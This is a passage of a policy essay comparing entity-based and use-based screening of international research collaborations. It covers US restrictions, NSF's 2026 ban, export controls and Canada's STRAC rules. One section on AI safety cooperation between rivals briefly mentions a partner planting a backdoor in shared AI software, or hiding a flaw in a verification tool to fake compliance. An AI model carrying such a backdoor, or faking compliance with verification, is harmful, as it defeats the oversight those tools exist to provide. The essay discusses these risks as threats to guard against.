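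The *Protecting American Research and Talent Act* (2025) would apply the Section 238 wording to every federal agency. It would allow waivers only for universities where fewer than 15 per cent of students are international and no more than about a twentieth of those come from countries of concern. A university could be ineligible for a waiver for malaria research because its business school recruits abroad. This condition is strange because it screens the American partner and has no obvious bearing on whether anything harmful would pass to the foreign one.

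Lawmakers have also begun to consider a project's purpose again. A draft of the U.S. Congress's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) would bar federal award money from supporting research collaborations with any party on a US restricted list, or with individuals associated with one. A related amendment, filed with the U.S. House (2026) in June, would allow waivers for work essential to a clearly defined scientific or public health purpose that could not reasonably be achieved otherwise. In the Senate, the June 2026 defence bill would only extend the existing ban, according to BillSponsor.

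### Enforcement in 2026

In January, without waiting for new laws, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, issued the memorandum behind the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. According to AAU, the memo prohibits collaboration with, and equipment from, companies on the separate list of Chinese military companies, and adds spot checks and automated vetting. The list includes the drone maker DJI, so a laboratory doing fundamental research with Pentagon money would have to photograph its test fields with another company's drone, even if no image ever left the campus.

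In July the State Department's attention to donors became public when CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* (2026) reported, from official records, that universities had taken millions of dollars from foreign parties on US government watch lists and that the department was cracking down. Taking such money is not always unlawful. The Entity List, for example, restricts what Americans send to a listed party but not what they accept from it. A donor's name and the amount given do not show whether the donor got rights to the results or anything else in return, so officials would have to read the contract. Universities also may not always know who their donors are.

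On 17 August the Pentagon told 30 universities to audit their academic, financial and research ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organisations linked to "rebranded" Confucius Institutes, and to report by 31 August. The Department of War (2026) said that their eligibility for future federal research funding was at stake and that it expected steps including the "termination of problematic partnerships".

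The mention of rebranding stems from experience with Confucius Institutes, which were language and culture centres on American campuses with ties to the Chinese government. Congress restricted Pentagon money to universities that hosted them, and by late 2024 only one was left, at an institution with no Pentagon funding. But the Pentagon evidently believes that some continued under other names, much as a company on the Entity List can register a subsidiary.

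The Pentagon has not explained how it chose the 30 institutions. The names, which DefenseScoop obtained for *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* (2026), range from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Bryant University and Northeastern State University in Tahlequah, Oklahoma. Physics World (2026) noted that the administration had already criticised prominent universities, especially Harvard, over antisemitism and diversity policies. That history gives universities some reason to suspect other motives, although it would not explain why a small Oklahoma university is on the list.

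In the law firm note *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026) advised universities not to end foreign relationships automatically. They recommended sorting ties by risk and recording the reasons for keeping the safer ones. They also suggested identifying the order's legal authority. This is careful advice for an audit that had to cover a whole university in two weeks.

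By October, the Pentagon reported that all 30 universities had dealt with their ties to listed institutions, in more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Some of these actions were precautionary and involved partners that were not on the list. The Pentagon praised seven universities, including Penn State and Virginia Tech, for going beyond minimum compliance. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) reported that higher education groups had opposed the audit. Its headline describes the "actions" as agreements, but the Pentagon's phrase is vaguer and might cover several steps towards ending one agreement.

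Supporters of entity screening can take encouragement from this. The Section 1286 list was public and the universities had research security staff, yet they ended these ties only after a threat to their funding. Disclosure and advice had apparently not been enough. Going beyond the list can also be sensible, because the Pentagon updates it only occasionally and a university may know things about a partner that officials don't.

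The count of terminations is still weak evidence of harm prevented. The Pentagon's announcement did not describe what any of the partnerships did, and it would have looked the same if all of them had been music student exchanges. Universities also have an incentive to end harmless partnerships. A university that keeps one risks its federal funding if officials disagree, while ending one mostly hurts a few professors and their foreign colleagues. Administrators will therefore tend to cut ties in doubtful cases, which is consistent with the precautionary terminations.

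### What a co-authored paper shows

Much of the pressure for this came from Moolenaar's committee. It published *CCP on the Quad* in 2024, then two reports in late 2025, one on joint institutes between American and Chinese universities and one on the Energy Department's research security. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the committee argues that joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships carry American-funded research and know-how into China's military-civil fusion system. It wants agencies and universities to check partners more strictly.

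In February 2026, for example, Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford University professor, citing allegations in a House report that the professor had done NASA-funded research with someone at the University of Science and Technology of China. The professor had also held a post at HPSTAR, a Chinese high-pressure research centre under the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Both the centre and the academy are on the Entity List. About 58 of the professor's co-authored papers acknowledged support from the US Energy Department, and 31 of those, going back to 2013, were with HPSTAR.

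A count like this combines two facts printed in each paper, the authors' institutions and the funders they thank. Scientists thank funders for many reasons, including a salary, a student's stipend or a few days on a government-owned instrument, so an acknowledgement doesn't establish that the agency paid for the joint part of the work. A total that starts in 2013 also includes papers published before Congress ordered the Section 1286 list.

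As with the crop project, any harm would come less from the published paper, which anyone can read, than from contact between the researchers working on it. Studying materials under extreme pressure helps explain the interiors of planets and what happens to metal inside a nuclear warhead. A physicist at a weapons academy would gain more from learning how to run such an experiment well than from reading the result.

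On that view, 31 papers with one centre are much stronger evidence than one paper with a former student, because they suggest a long working relationship. The post at HPSTAR suggests that the professor also had duties there. A screener could reasonably investigate a professor with that record without assuming that any secrets had been shared. A rule that treats the first joint paper with any listed employer as a risk lacks that justification.

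Some agencies have gone further and treated a co-author's foreign address as the problem. A unit of the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, flagged papers with foreign co-authors. It then required research centres to promise that the American authors would not work with those co-authors again, according to R&D World. NASA told some grantees they might be sued under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, for breaking the Wolf Amendment.

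Universities mostly reply that they already do a great deal. AAU's 2026 summary describes tighter conflict-of-interest rules, reviews of foreign gifts and contracts, training, and closer work with the FBI. AAU also supported several of the laws, including Section 1286, but it warns Congress against new requirements that are "duplicative, unnecessary, or counterproductive". The record supports part of this reply. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 led to a requirement that universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research money run security programmes. Congress was asking for new rules even though, in February 2026, the agencies still had not put the certification for that requirement into effect.

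But training and disclosure forms show only that a university has a process. They don't answer the committee's specific charge about what one Stanford professor did while universities were adopting such processes. Neither side has published evidence of what HPSTAR's scientists learned from the collaboration that they could not have read in a journal. Finding out would require the visit records, the shared code and data, and the correspondence between the two laboratories.

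## The case for judging the project by what it does

Records of what the two laboratories did together might settle the Stanford case, and advocates of use screening think officials should check those records first. Their position is older than most of the lists. American scientists developed it in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using American universities to catch up in military technology.

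### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers scheduled for an optics conference in San Diego, and the authors withdrew about 100 of them at short notice. A National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the physicist and former Cornell University president Dale Corson, was already studying how far the government should restrict scientific communication. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report, found that universities were a minor route for Soviet technology gathering.

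The panel recommended leaving university research, whether basic or applied, unrestricted unless the technology met all four of its conditions. The technology had to be developing fast, with a short time from basic science to application. It had to have identifiable direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States also had to be the only source of the information, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

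The hypothetical crop-drone project would probably not be restricted under this test. Object detection is developing quickly and has military uses, but anyone can download a general-purpose detector, so refusing the company would keep little from its government. The fourth condition exempts a great deal of research today, because China is itself a leading source in many of the fields that worry American officials. Because the test restricts a project only when all four conditions hold, it lets some risky projects through to avoid restricting harmless ones.

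The panel's report, the founding text of use screening, allowed officials to consider nationality, but only after the project itself had proved sensitive. In a small grey area, where a project met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the panel accepted two measures. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly in a project it funded, and it could have 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, although the university would keep the right to publish.

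The 1985 White House directive on fundamental research, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), has no category between classified and open research. Under it, funding agencies must decide before making an award whether to classify the work, and may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Congress has used this broad exception for the Wolf Amendment and for the Pentagon's ban on work with institutions on the Section 1286 list.

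Much of the evidence behind the Corson report is out of date. Few Soviet scientists worked in American laboratories, but Americans now write more papers with Chinese scientists than with those of any other country. Scientific exchange may no longer be the minor channel for losing technology that it was in 1982. But the four conditions don't depend on that finding, because they concern what a given technology would do for a rival. An official could apply them to one project or to ten thousand.

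### JASON's advice to the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) twice asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, whether the old approach could survive competition with China. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) accepted that some actions of the Chinese government and its institutions had broken the norms of open science, but found that the scale of the problem was poorly defined. JASON recommended reaffirming NSDD-189 and warned against new intermediate controls on whole areas of unclassified research.

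JASON's main remedy was disclosure. Hiding a foreign salary or a second laboratory would be a breach of research integrity, much like hiding a conflict of interest with a drug company. It also wanted NSF and the universities to develop tools for weighing the risks and benefits of particular projects.

In the second report, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), JASON advised NSF against trying to maintain a comprehensive list of sensitive fields and recommended identifying sensitive projects as they arose. Fields are too broad for this purpose. Quantum science, for example, includes both abstract theories of magnetism and sensors that might one day help a submarine navigate, and listing the whole field would treat them alike. But identifying sensitive projects individually requires reviewers who understand the research, which applying a list does not.

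### Why the project may be the better guide

Partners with spotless credentials can do dangerous work. In 2001 Jackson, Ramshaw and colleagues, at two Australian public research institutions, reported adding a single gene to the mousepox virus while looking for a way to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice from a naturally resistant strain, including some that had been vaccinated. Biologists worried that the same change might work on smallpox, a close relative that infects people. Screening by ownership, funding or affiliation would not have flagged the team, but a reviewer who asked what the project might produce could have flagged the work.

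Suspect partners mostly do harmless work. According to the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025), which campaigns against broad limits on such work, Steven Kivelson, a physicist who studies exotic states of matter, told *Science* that a recent paper of his depended on computing resources from collaborators in China, some of them his former students. Kivelson sees no military application in the foreseeable future and called the idea of keeping the research secret "sort of ludicrous" given how distant any use would be. He has a stake in the answer, but he is essentially applying the Corson panel's first condition, and other physicists could check his claim without knowing anything about his co-authors. In this case, the American side also gained a useful capability from the collaboration.

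Judging each project by what it does also has an advantage when harmful projects are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that American scientists have 1,000 joint projects with one suspect university and that five of them would help its country's army. A ban on the university would stop all five, along with 995 harmless projects, or 199 for every harmful one. A review that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would stop about 50 harmless projects, or 12 to 13 for every harmful one it stops, but it would miss one harmful project. Whether the review is better than the ban depends on how much damage that project would do, and the review loses its advantage if reviewers can't identify harmful projects from their descriptions.

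A use screener can also change a project instead of refusing it. In the crop-drone case, the laboratory could agree to deliver and publish a model that runs on an office computer but leave out the version that fits on a drone in flight, and the farmers would still get their maps. An entity screener who objects to the company doesn't have this option, because redesigning the project won't change who owns the company.

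The argument that money moves between projects is weaker here than for companies. NSF mostly pays American institutions, and Chinese co-authors' own universities or government pay them. The Chinese side may save some effort by sharing the work, but no American grant frees up its budget for munitions. The argument about know-how still applies, so a careful reviewer screening projects by use would look at what the partner will learn to do as well as at the planned paper.

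### End-use controls in export law

American export law has a more developed form of use screening than any university rule. Most ordinary goods need no licence for most destinations, but Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which also contains the rules for the Entity List, requires one for certain uses. An exporter needs a licence to send anything subject to US export rules, however ordinary, if it knows that the item will go into nuclear explosives or chemical or biological weapons. Similar rules cover certain missiles and drones.

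Suppose a US firm sells spray nozzles to the crop-drone company. The nozzles are too coarse to appear on the control list, and the company passes the Affiliates Rule, so the firm can ship without a licence. Then one of the company's engineers emails to ask how the nozzles would perform with a nerve agent. The firm now needs a licence to sell the same customer more of the same nozzles. BIS would refuse the licence if it judged that the sale would make a material contribution to a chemical weapon.

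The drone rule works slightly differently. For buyers in certain countries, including China, it depends on whether the drone can fly at least 300 kilometres, and a farm drone can fly only a few. But an exporter also needs a licence if it knows its goods are going into drones in one of those countries and cannot find out the drones' range. The Affiliates Rule treats uncertainty the same way.

Military uses that don't involve these weapons fall under narrower rules that apply to particular countries. For China the general rule covers a set list of products, while for Russia it covers nearly everything subject to US export rules. "Military end use" includes building an item into a weapon and helping to operate, maintain or repair one. A "military end user" can be an army, a national police force, or any company whose work is meant to support military end uses. BIS names some of these companies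 but warns that its list is incomplete, so an exporter who finds no match still has to consider what the customer does.

The regulations define knowledge to include both positive knowledge and "awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will be. Officials can infer that awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS gives examples of warning signs, such as a customer who turns down routine installation and training, or a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. An exporter who sees such a sign has to look into it before shipping. One who had no reason for suspicion has not broken these rules, even if the goods end up in a weapon. The Affiliates Rule would make the same exporter strictly liable for missing an owner.

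BIS can also supply the knowledge itself by telling a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use. Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters. In August 2022 the chip designer Nvidia disclosed one about its A100 and H100 AI chips. The government wanted to address the risk that customers in China and Russia would put them to military use. Another letter in April 2025 covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier limits, and cited the risk of its use in a Chinese supercomputer.

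These letters show how a control on use can become a control on destination. The government justified the licence requirement by how the chips might be used, but applied it to all of China, so a game studio in Shanghai needed the same licence as an army laboratory. That makes sense if officials believe they cannot tell the two apart once the chips have arrived. It also means that an exporter who receives such a letter no longer has to judge how the chips will be used.

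### NSF's TRUST framework

In June 2024, a few months after JASON's second report, NSF announced its own process for reviewing projects, Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST). Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's head of research security, said that the United States could not keep leading in science while "fixated on achieving zero risk", as Mervis recalls in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026).

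Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* summarises TRUST's three groups of questions. The first covers which foreign appointments the leading researchers hold and who else supports their research. The second covers whether researchers disclosed what NSF's rules required. The third covers whether the work has foreseeable national security applications. JASON's advice shaped this last group most directly.

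Anyone who currently takes part in a "malign" foreign talent programme, as federal law defines it, cannot lead an NSF project. Other foreign posts and funding do not automatically disqualify a researcher, but NSF may ask for contracts or other documents and may want the university to review the arrangement. A researcher who makes incomplete disclosures can lose eligibility for funding. If the work has a foreseeable security application, NSF may look more closely and agree protective measures with the university. Breaking such an agreement can also put the funding at risk.

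NSF first applied the framework to quantum research in fiscal 2025 and planned to extend the review to the other key technologies that Congress had named in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. An astronomer's proposal would have attracted little attention under this plan, no matter which foreign university the co-author came from.

Only the third group of questions is strictly use screening. A scientist with an undisclosed salary from a Chinese university would have trouble under TRUST even if the project had no apparent security use. The framework was an alternative to a list because a worrying tie led to further questions, and NSF could fund the project if the answers and safeguards satisfied it.

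### NSF changes course

On 8 July 2026 NSF announced that it would stop trying to manage the risk for one class of partners. Its letter *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (NSF 26-022) gave notice of a two-part policy. NSF would not fund work whose purpose was research in collaboration with parties on US restricted lists, or with their employees. Senior researchers on an NSF award could not collaborate with such parties on the funded project, and for the length of the award they could not hold a position with one or take research support from one, even for unrelated work.

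Researchers and their universities would have to certify compliance when submitting a proposal. The policy draws on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won't Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) names Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China among the institutions affected.

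NSF gave two reasons. First, the government had already determined that these parties' behaviour warranted restrictions, so NSF concluded that mitigating the risk of working with them was "not sufficient". Second, a ban would match the Department of War's approach, making the rules more consistent and reducing paperwork. Keiser, by then acting chief of staff, told a House committee that the work was "a matter of protecting American competitiveness and national security", according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, called the policy "commendable and commonsense" and urged every other agency to follow.

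The first reason depends on a doubtful inference from a party's listing to the risk of doing research with it. Other agencies drew up these lists to decide who may buy American goods, sell telecoms equipment or use American banks. The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that one of the agencies is Customs and Border Protection, which acts against foreign producers largely because of forced labour. A listing is good evidence that officials had a serious objection to a party, but weaker evidence that a joint paper on earthquakes with that party would transfer anything harmful, which is the question TRUST was supposed to answer. NSF relied on the listings rather than on a project in which its safeguards had failed, and there had hardly been time for such a case to arise under TRUST.

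Moolenaar's defence was broader because he objected to funding work with "human rights abusers" as well as with security risks. On that view, the government should refuse some partners whatever the project might transfer, so no review of projects could satisfy the objection. This is a reasonable position for a funder, but it is an argument about whom to associate with rather than what a project does.

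A better argument for the ban is that it is predictable. Under TRUST, scientists could not be sure how NSF would regard a partner until it had looked at the proposal, and a university with thousands of grants had to guess. With a published list, they know in advance. NSF's scientific staff are also not intelligence analysts, and may be poor judges of how a foreign army would use a new material.

That predictability depends on what counts as collaboration, which the letter did not define. Steptoe suggested that joint publications, visiting scholars and shared data might all qualify. It also warned that a reckless false certification could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act, and it could not tell whether the ban would apply to existing awards. NSF appeared to be reading the term broadly and had indicated that co-authorship might be affected, according to the University of Kentucky's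 *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026). The ban also seems unlikely to reduce paperwork, at least in the first year. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute told its researchers not to assume that their usual publishing practices were still allowed, and its *General Research Security Requirements* sends them to the compliance office rather than have them check 12 frequently updated lists themselves.

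Scientists objected more fundamentally. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who had organised hundreds of colleagues against Moolenaar's earlier bill, thought the policy would only harm American science, according to a Chinese-language account of *Science*'s reporting, 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作”* (2026). Denis Simon, a former senior administrator at Duke Kunshan University in China, expected Moolenaar to press for more names on the lists, which would now determine who could work with NSF's grantees. Similar moves at NASA and the National Institutes of Health had already led Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities to worry in the spring that agencies cared more about "who you publish with than what science you are actually publishing" (SEJ's *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*).

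Simon's worry also applies to omissions, because officials can keep names off the lists for reasons unrelated to research, as they did with DeepSeek. Mervis points out that Tsinghua University is also absent from the lists and had just hired Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry, from the University of California, Berkeley. An NSF-funded chemist could therefore keep working with Yaghi in Beijing, subject to TRUST, but not with a less famous chemist at Nanjing University who studied the same materials.

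The ban may also conflict with NSDD-189, which allows restrictions on the conduct of unclassified fundamental research only where a statute provides for them. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) shows that Moolenaar's bill to write similar rules into law was still before Congress when NSF announced its policy. NSF could reply that it is choosing what to fund, and that the directive never obliged it to fund any particular partnership. That reply defends the ban on joint projects better than the ban on holding an unrelated post.

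NSF has since made some concessions. The draft of its new grant rules included the ban and also followed a White House budget office proposal to restrict collaboration with a wide range of countries. The University of California was among those who urged NSF not to finalise it. After more than 3,000 comments, NSF published a revised version on 28 October 2026 and took further comments until 27 November. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB, 2026) welcomed the changes, noting in its comments that the revision drops the language modelled on the budget office's proposal, ties the ban to named lists, adopts definitions from statute, and protects international conferences and exchanges where scientists share information openly and reciprocally.

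The current proposal, which McKenzie (2026) describes as "watered-down" in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, still includes the ban on listed parties. McKenzie reports that the rules were not final in early December, when research organisations were warning that the restrictions could complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. NSF intends to introduce the ban during fiscal 2027, which runs until the end of September 2027.

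Not every agency has moved the same way. The Energy Department still begins with the work, as the Corson panel did. At the same House hearing, a department official described a matrix that helps its laboratories judge how sensitive a piece of unclassified work is before they decide who gets access to it. The department can then impose safeguards, or refuse funding if safeguards would not be enough.

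### AI safety research with a rival

AI safety is a hard case for both approaches. Rival governments share an interest in keeping AI systems under control, but each suspects the other of wanting the technology for military advantage. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assumed the partner was a rival and compared kinds of work. They noted that existing guidance tells researchers to check a partner's identity and the general field, but seldom covers the details of a technology.

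There are precedents from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the warheads. Someone screening by entity would have had to refuse the transfer, even though it made Americans safer.

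Bucknall and colleagues looked for four risks in each area of safety research. Joint work could advance the world's most capable AI systems, because some safety methods also make models more useful. It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side. It could expose sensitive information unrelated to AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. And it could give a malicious partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

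Bucknall and colleagues judged research on verification to be one of the two easier areas for cooperation. Verification means ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Confirming what a developer has declared teaches neither side much about building better models. The risk grows with access, since inspectors in a data centre might notice its security systems, and research on checks built into chips might require detailed knowledge of the chips. A rival could also hide a flaw in a verification tool that would let it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

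The other easier area is shared protocols, meaning written standards and good practice for things like reporting AI accidents or protecting the files that contain a trained model. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to agree on them. The danger is more political, because governments and companies have long used standards bodies to favour their own industries. The details also matter, since two countries can agree on how an outsider should check the security of a model's files without revealing how either protects its own.

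Shared infrastructure is riskier. A joint computing cluster has the farm drone's dual-use problem in an especially clear form, because it could run safety experiments one day and train something dangerous the next. But sharing a cluster also lets each side see some of what the other is doing, which makes a secret advantage less likely. Software for testing models is much safer to share, and the British and Singaporean governments' institutes have already released such packages publicly.

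Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, vary most in risk. Testers checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack try to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use can also make the model better at other tasks. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one such technique, and developers later built it into some systems. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a score to aim for. Joint work on whether models produce false or biased answers carries much less risk, and so does research on why test results are unreliable, for example because a model saw the questions during training.

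Bucknall and colleagues did not tell governments to avoid cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations, and they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. Their ratings are reasoned judgements about types of work, without data on what past collaborations leaked. Two of their four risks also depend on who the partner is, since an ally that gained a relative advantage or had the chance to plant a backdoor would cause less alarm, so screening projects by use cannot fully address those risks by itself. It can still separate safer projects from riskier ones with the same partner, which NSF's ban would not do. An American researcher could not spend an NSF grant on a verification project with a scientist at the University of Science and Technology of China, although Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could most easily share this kind of work.

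## Rules that test both the partner and the project

Some rules stop a transfer only when the partner is worrying and the project is sensitive. Under such a rule, a scientist could keep studying earthquakes with a colleague at a listed Chinese university, and would have to stop only if they moved on to something a foreign army could use. Canada has the most developed version for universities. Since November 2026, the United States has had a similar rule for data centres that rent out AI chips.

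### Canada's two lists

Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern (STRAC) took effect in May 2024. It covers university grants from the three federal research councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research infrastructure. ISED's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023), from the federal industry department, bars a grant only if the research aims to advance a listed technology and someone working on it has a current tie to a listed institution. The department strongly encourages sensitive research with like-minded partners.

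The technology list divides fields such as AI and the life sciences into sub-categories, and only research in a sub-category counts. The other list names universities, institutes and laboratories connected to foreign military, defence or state security bodies. Canada calls the policy "country-agnostic", but the University of Lethbridge tells its researchers that the named organisations come from China, Iran and Russia.

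A tie can be a job, an appointment or research done at the institution. It can also be money or help in kind, such as laboratory space, software or data. Past ties don't count, so a student who has left a listed university can join a sensitive project as long as they have no formal obligation to return.

Using a listed technology is different from advancing it. In the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a social scientist who uses AI to sort data is not advancing AI, but if the scientist improves the AI along the way, the funder has to be told. If a grant pays for several projects and even one advances a listed technology, the whole grant counts as sensitive.

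### Four versions of the crop-drone project

Suppose the university laboratory in the invented case applies for a federal grant to go with the drone company's money. Suppose also that the defence university where the company's chief scientist has a second post is on Canada's list. (If the company paid for everything, STRAC would not apply, because it governs only federal grants.)

In the mildest version, the laboratory trains an off-the-shelf detector on the company's photographs and produces maps of diseased plants. The chief scientist stays at home, and the visiting engineer works only for the company. Neither of STRAC's conditions is met, so it is not an obstacle.

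The chief scientist might then join the project as a named collaborator. This would give the team a tie to a listed institution, but STRAC still wouldn't prevent the grant, because the laboratory is only using an existing detector. The Pentagon's ban doesn't distinguish between using a detector and developing one.

A more ambitious laboratory might design a new detector that is accurate and small enough to run on a drone in flight, which would probably advance a listed AI technology. But if the chief scientist stays out of the project, nobody on the team has a listed tie and the grant can go ahead. The state fund's 20 per cent stake, the ministry's research money and the company's headquarters make no difference, because STRAC covers researchers' ties to research institutions, not company ownership.

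The application is refused only if it involves both the new detector and the chief scientist. Even then, the laboratory can save it by dropping the scientist, or the scientist can save it by resigning from the defence university.

The version with the new detector and without the chief scientist is the most troubling. The engineer would spend a year learning how to build the detector, then go home and perhaps work alongside the chief scientist. The government does tell grant holders to keep colleagues with listed ties away from sensitive work, but that precaution applies only inside the laboratory. STRAC works well when a partner sends its own suspect researchers, but poorly when it sends somebody else.

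The distinction between using a technology and advancing it is also hard to maintain. Retraining a detector on pictures of thistles is use, while redesigning it to find smaller objects than before is an advance, and a project can drift from one to the other in a few months. A researcher who notices this has to tell the funder and hold off on the sensitive part until the funder approves it. The government advises caution in doubtful cases on the reasonable ground that researchers know their own work best, but wanting the grant may bias their judgment.

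### Joint papers and spot checks

The American roboticist who wanted to write a paper about apples with a former student would have fewer worries in Canada. Even if the student's university were on the Canadian list, the roboticist could write the paper and still apply for a sensitive grant, as long as the student had no part in the work the grant paid for. According to the Government of Canada, co-writing a paper does not tie an author to the co-author's employer.

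A paper that reports work done under a sensitive grant, however, counts as part of the funded research, so including a co-author with a listed tie may breach the policy. The government allows a team member who leaves for a listed institution to remain an author in recognition of work done before the move. It also allows large international consortia to name their usual hundreds or thousands of authors, provided that those with listed ties took no direct part in the funded research.

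Canadian researchers apply both tests to themselves. Those with a named role on a sensitive grant sign a form stating that they have no listed ties. Twice a year, the funders check small random samples of grants they have already awarded. To check for ties, they send Public Safety Canada, the federal security department, each signatory's name and primary affiliation and the grant's title and abstract. The chief scientist's primary affiliation is the drone company, so officials would have to find the post at the defence university themselves.

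Researchers who make a false statement can lose the grant and, in serious cases, permanently lose eligibility for federal funding, according to ISED. But the form is only compulsory for researchers who classify their own project as sensitive, so those who wrongly say it only uses existing technology never sign one unless a spot check catches the error.

### Case-by-case review of company partners

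Canada's older policy, the National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships of July 2021, would cover much of what STRAC leaves out about the drone company. The guidelines apply to selected federal grants for work with private companies. Applicants answer the "Know your research" and "Know your partner" questions on a risk assessment form and attach a plan to reduce any risks they find.

The Government of Canada's *Progress Report on the Implementation of Canada's National Security Guidelines* describes what happens next. Staff at the granting agency compare the form with public sources. An internal committee discusses each doubtful application and refers the most worrying to Public Safety Canada, usually after scientific reviewers have approved them. Public Safety Canada then picks an agency, which may be the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, to lead the security assessment.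 The granting agency makes the final decision after receiving that advice.

Reviewers can therefore weigh the state fund, the ministry's money and the chief scientist's second post against what the detector can do. As NSF could under its TRUST framework, they can also ask for changes, such as keeping the visiting engineer away from the in-flight version. But applicants can't work out the answer in advance, as most can under STRAC by reading two lists.

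Review also takes longer. In the year to March 2024, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), which ran the pilot, met its deadline for about 74 per cent of decisions that needed no security assessment and about 14 per cent of those that did. Part of the gap arose because the deadlines did not allow for the ten weeks that an assessment takes, a problem NSERC planned to fix.

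### What the refusals show

Security refusals under the guidelines are rare and became rarer. The Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* lists 32 refusals among 1,739 applications from July 2021 to March 2023, and 4 among 1,140 in the following year. In that second period, the funders referred 24 applications for security review. Officials judged 7 to be low risk, wanted more safeguards for 13 and found the risk in 4 impossible to manage. Four of the 13 then failed on scientific merit, and the funders paid for the other nine. Many more applications failed on merit than on security that year, with scientific reviewers turning down 364.

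The figures for the pilot vary between documents. The progress report lists 48 referrals and 32 refusals among 1,158 applications up to July 2022. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity* covers the pilot up to January 2023 and gives a referral rate of 3.2 per cent. It reports that 68 per cent of the referred projects posed an unmanageable risk, 2 per cent a manageable one and 30 per cent a low one. Those percentages match 47 assessed cases with 32 refusals, so all three documents seem to count the same 32 refusals over different periods.

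If so, the decline started earlier than the annual comparison suggests. The funders refused 32 of the 1,158 applications from the first twelve months (2.8 per cent) and apparently none of the roughly 580 that followed up to March 2023. They refused about 0.4 per cent in the following year.

Better applications may account for part of this. The share of applicants who identified their risks accurately rose from 47 to 65 per cent, and 82 per cent of successful applicants proposed suitable safeguards. An applicant's answer counted as accurate if the agency agreed with it, which is a weaker standard than knowing what the partner would do with the research. Officials also became more willing to attach conditions. The second year included a new biomedical fund, which accounted for 10 of the 24 referrals and had no security refusals. In NSERC's programme alone, officials refused 4 of 14 referred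 applications, compared with 32 of 48 in the pilot.

The refused applications also changed, at least as officials described them. In the pilot, officials noted that the refused partners had public ties to states known to target universities and companies, a record of breaking trade controls, or both. A year later, they described the refused projects as sensitive research with a partner that had such ties. Although reviewers were free to weigh the facts as they liked, their refusals came close to matching STRAC's two conditions.

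None of these numbers measures harm prevented. Nobody knows what the 36 refused projects would have led to, and refusal only withholds federal money, so a company that badly wants the results can pay for the work itself. The figures also leave out researchers with risky partners who will have decided not to apply. Deterring them was the policy's biggest success if their projects were dangerous, but an uncounted loss if they were harmless. Refusals would also fall if dishonest partners had learned how to fill in the form.

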